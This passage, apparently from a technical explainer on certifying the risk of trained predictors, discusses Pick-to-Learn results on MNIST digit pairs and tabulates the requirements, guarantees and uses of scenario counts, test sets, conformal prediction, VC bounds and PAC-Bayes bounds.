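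Pick-to-Learn needs no prior and certifies a single network, but it trains that network on only a small subset of the data. On pairs of MNIST digits, Bazinet and colleagues trained on between 0.7% and 3.4% of the images, and test error was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. The bound on the average loss was lowest about halfway through the run, before the subset had grown to its full size. The bound allows the user to stop at any saved version of the network without further correction.

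### Which method to use

| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario count | Independent draws, and a convex program or a learner with the preference property | Bound on the trained predictor's risk for all but a fraction β of training sets | Data are scarce and k is a small share of N |
| Test set | Independent draws kept out of training | The same, for a predictor trained on the remaining data | Data are plentiful, or the count is unavailable or doubtful |
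| Conformal prediction, standard | Exchangeable calibration data kept out of training | Bound on the average risk over calibration sets | Any model needs a prediction region, and the user recalibrates often |
| Conformal prediction, exact binomial threshold | Independent calibration draws kept out of training | Bound on the risk for all but a fraction β of calibration sets | One calibration has to last |
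| VC bound | Independent draws and a class of finite dimension | Bound on every predictor in the class at once | The training procedure is unknown and N is very large |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Independent draws and a prior fixed without the certifying data | Bound on the average risk of a randomised predictor | A randomised network should learn from the data that certify it |
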